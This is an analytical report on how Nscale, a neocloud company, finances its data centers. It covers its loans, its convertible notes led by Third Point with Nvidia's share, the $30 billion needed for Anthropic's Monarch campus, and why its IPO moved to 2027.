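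The lender expects to be repaid from the customer's payments, so it needs a powered site and a firm tenant before it lends. Until the site has electricity, the customer cannot accept the machines and doesn't have to pay, while the chips lose value. If there is no tenant, the lender would have to rely on reselling used chips. A contract with Microsoft is especially useful because Microsoft is very unlikely to run out of money. Loughton now has no tenant and no power date before the 2030s, so Nscale would struggle to borrow against it on similar terms.

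On 31 August Nscale announced two more loans, of up to $1.85 billion for its site in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for its site in Madison, North Carolina. Both received investment-grade ratings, meaning the rating agencies considered default fairly unlikely. Nscale has a contract with Microsoft for the Ward County site. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* notes that Nscale did not identify an anchor customer for Madison, although it has secured power there. Nscale probably has a customer it hasn't named, since it would be hard to get such a rating for machines nobody had agreed to rent.

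The Texas loan covers only a small part of the site's cost. At the cost per GPU in Portugal, the 104,000 chips originally planned for Texas and the building to house them would cost about $10.7 billion, nearly six times the loan. Nscale may be borrowing for one phase at a time, or Microsoft may be paying some of the cost in advance.

Customer prepayments are the third source of money. They reduce how much a neocloud has to borrow and show lenders that the customer expects the site to open.

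The table shows Nscale's main announced financings.

| Date | Financing | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | sale of shares | $155 million | general funding |
| September 2025 | sale of shares | $1.1 billion | general funding |
| February 2026 | loan backed by GPUs | $1.4 billion | chips for signed contracts in Europe |
| March 2026 | sale of shares | $2 billion | general funding |
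| by May 2026 | Narvik loan | $790 million | first phase at Narvik |
| July 2026 | revolving credit | $900 million | data center construction |
| August 2026 | two site loans | $3.05 billion | Texas and North Carolina |
| September 2026 | convertible notes | $3.36 billion | general funding |

The Narvik lenders are four commercial banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency, according to The Next Web. Nscale can borrow from the revolving credit facility, repay it and borrow again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out* that twelve banks provide the facility.

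These financings total about $12.8 billion, but Nscale has not received all of it. Although it had signed the $1.4 billion loan in February, its debt rose only from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million at the end of June. By 30 September, its debt had reached $5.5 billion. If that figure includes the convertible notes already paid for, Nscale had drawn about $3.1 billion of its other loans, roughly half the amount available.

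In July, Nscale also agreed to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco software company, for $1.65 billion, Yang reports. Paying in cash would use up most of the money Nscale raised from shareholders in March.

### The $30 billion for the Anthropic campus

Nscale still needs at least $30 billion for Anthropic's Monarch campus, more than twice the total of all the financings in the table. It had no binding commitments for that money when it filed its S-1.

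The contract could support a large loan, but it leaves little room for mistakes. If lenders provided 80% of the $30 billion, or $24 billion, at 8% interest, and Nscale repaid them in equal annual payments over the six-year contract, it would owe them about $5.2 billion a year. Anthropic would pay about $7.4 billion a year, leaving $2.2 billion for fuel, staff, repairs and a return to shareholders. The buildings and generators would still have some value after six years, though the chips might have little.

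In this example, if Nscale had already drawn the whole loan and the campus opened a year late, the company would owe about $1.9 billion in interest with no income from the site. Nscale could limit this cost by drawing the loan in stages and opening one building at a time.

Shareholders would have to provide the other $6 billion. The IPO was supposed to raise up to $3 billion, and the convertible notes came to $3.36 billion. Together they would just about cover the $6 billion, but only if Nscale spent none of the money on its losses, Anyscale or other sites. Nscale did not reserve the IPO proceeds for Monarch. According to Rijo, the S-1 lists their use as "general corporate purposes", including data centers, technology and operating expenses.

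The IPO would therefore have raised only a tenth of the $30 billion directly. It would also have made borrowing easier, according to people familiar with the matter cited in 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese report on the postponement. Lenders are usually reassured when a company is listed, because it has to publish regular accounts and can sell more shares if it gets into difficulty. Anthropic can also end the contract if Nscale fails to get the financing, according to the same report.

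### The convertible notes and Nvidia's share

Nscale (2026) announced on 25 September that it had raised $3.36 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, usually at a lower price than new investors pay. The American investment firm Third Point led the round. *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Apollo, Citadel and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council among the other investors.

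The notes are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on particular chips or buildings. The notes convert into shares when Nscale completes its IPO, at a discount of at least 10% to the IPO price. The discount shrinks as Nscale's valuation rises toward $30 billion, and above that level the conversion price stays fixed.

Stanciuc pointed out that nobody had explained what this limit would mean if Nscale listed at $35 billion. It would seem to favor the noteholders. With a 10% discount at $30 billion, they would get their shares at a $27 billion valuation, about 23% below the price in a $35 billion IPO.

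Nscale had been seeking $3.5 billion, of which about $2 billion was to come from Nvidia and up to $1.5 billion from other investors. Nvidia committed $2 billion, about 60% of the round, while the other investors provided $1.36 billion, which left the round $140 million short. The investment was small for Nvidia, whose holdings in companies that buy its chips Stanciuc put at around $99 billion.

Nscale received $2.36 billion at closing, as 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026) reported. This presumably included the first $1 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia was to pay the remaining $1 billion on 16 November, for notes or non-voting shares.

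It is unclear whether that payment went through. Nscale's amended S-1 came out four days before the due date, and 东方财富网's account of its finances in early December does not mention the payment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, the day of the amendment. Dina cites a report by The Information that venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to slow its dealmaking, and that Nvidia's deals with Nscale and another neocloud, Firmus, depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace. Nvidia had already signed an agreement for the second $1 billion, so a change of chief executive should not by itself have stopped the payment, but it could matter much more for any later investment.

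### From the first draft to the postponement

Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan by early February 2026 to prepare an IPO, according to *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* (Wang and Vinn, 2026). On 17 February it submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC. Confidential submission lets a company answer the regulator's questions before investors see its accounts. Nscale submitted amended drafts in May, June and August.

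In March, Nscale sold $2 billion of shares at a valuation of $14.6 billion. By August, Bloomberg was reporting that Nscale might list as early as September, according to Data Centre Review. Nscale published the S-1 on 18 September and closed the first part of the convertible notes a week later. It was seeking a valuation of up to $35 billion, according to press reports.

The market for new shares was strong at the time. IPOs had raised $161.4 billion worldwide by mid-September, the most since 2021, according to Bloomberg data cited by 杨. In the following weeks, the long wait for power at Loughton, Microsoft's exit and the delay at Glomfjord in Norway became public.

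On 10 November, The Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were considering pausing the listing until 2027. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Two days later, Nscale filed its amended S-1 with third-quarter estimates, so it was still preparing to list, even if it had begun to doubt the date.

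Bloomberg reported on 3 December that the IPO had moved to 2027. Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, although the date could still change. Management had hoped for a valuation of more than $30 billion, but investors had suggested $16 billion to $19 billion.

The investors' range was 10% to 30% above the March valuation, but Nscale's contract total had grown much faster, from $38.0 billion at the end of 2025 to $105.8 billion in November. Relative to contracts, the valuation had therefore fallen by more than half, from 38% of the year-end total to between 15% and 18% of the November total. The Anthropic agreements probably explain much of this drop, because they made up most of the growth in contracts and Nscale still had to find $30 billion to fulfill them.

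A lower valuation would leave Nscale's existing shareholders with a smaller stake. If Nscale sold $3 billion of new shares at a valuation of $30 billion, the buyers would own 10%. With a 10% discount, the noteholders would get another 12%, leaving about 78% for everyone else. At $16 billion, the new investors would own 19% and the noteholders 23%, leaving 58%. These figures include the new shares in the valuation and assume that Nvidia pays its second $1 billion. The founder and early investors could therefore gain a lot by waiting if they expected the price to recover.

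### Whether Nscale can afford to wait

In its November amendment, Nscale wrote, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth", a warning that growing companies often include. More worryingly, Nscale now expected to need more money in 2027, according to 东方财富网, after previously stating that its existing resources would last at least 12 months. The company had also slowed hiring until the IPO was complete. That would save little compared with the cost of Monarch, but it suggests that management was trying to preserve cash.

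Josh Payne, the chief executive, thinks Nscale can stay private. Some evidence supports this. Nscale raised all $12.8 billion in the table without a listing, and lenders to a single site care mostly about its power, tenant and construction. A private investor might also accept a price between the investors' $16 billion to $19 billion and the $30 billion management wanted.

Monarch makes this harder because its first phase is due by the first half of 2028. If Nscale lists in March 2027 and only then starts spending the proceeds, it will have at most 15 months to finish that phase, and its first buildings at Narvik are taking about 17. Nscale therefore has to order equipment and start building before the IPO, using money from private investors, lenders or Anthropic. It can probably stay private for several more months, but delaying Monarch's financing that long would put its largest contract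 at risk.

### How much Loughton contributed to the delay

The postponement was partly due to construction problems in the UK and Norway and weaker investor confidence in AI infrastructure, according to 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). The UK problems presumably include the Loughton data center, which Microsoft pulled out of three weeks before The Telegraph reported a possible delay.

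The direct financial effect of losing Loughton was too small to explain the lower valuation. The contract was probably worth a little under $4 billion, or about 3.7% of Nscale's total. Cutting a $30 billion valuation by the same percentage would reduce it by $1.1 billion, but the top of the investors' range was $11 billion lower. The $1.1 billion figure probably overstates the effect, because Nscale also no longer has to buy the chips for Loughton.

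The indirect effect may have been larger. In November, $99.4 billion of Nscale's contracts still depended on future deliveries. If Microsoft's exit convinced an investor that Nscale would deliver 80% of that amount instead of 90%, the revenue that investor expected would fall by about $10 billion. But investors had reasons to doubt the deliveries before Microsoft left. By September, the grid problem was public and The Information had criticized Nscale's unbuilt sites.

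The Norwegian delay is similar. The Glomfjord expansion is only about 2% of Nscale's active and contracted capacity, so the delay's cost was minor. But it may have made investors worry more about Nscale's ability to build than Loughton did, because Glomfjord already had electricity and Nscale could not blame the grid.

Other neoclouds had trouble with investors at the same time. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in November and in early December were still far below their earlier highs, 东方财富网 reported. Investors use both companies to judge Nscale's value, since all three rent out similar chips to some of the same customers. Firmus abandoned its IPO. None of these companies had a stake in Loughton, so their difficulties suggest that investors were losing confidence in neoclouds more widely. Part of the November fall may have come too late to influence the discussions The Telegraph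 reported on the 10th, but it would have made a quick return to the original plan less attractive.

The financing gap helps explain why investors offered so little. Anyone who bought shares in December 2026 would have had to expect Nscale to borrow tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps sell many more shares, before Monarch earned anything. The gap doesn't explain why management would choose to wait, because needing the money gave Nscale a strong reason to list soon.

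Nscale therefore most likely postponed the IPO because investors, concerned mainly about the market for neoclouds and the unfunded work at Monarch, would not pay the price it wanted. Loughton probably made them somewhat more cautious. Nscale would probably have postponed the listing even if Microsoft had stayed, because it would still have needed $30 billion for Monarch, and CoreWeave and Nebius shares would still have fallen.
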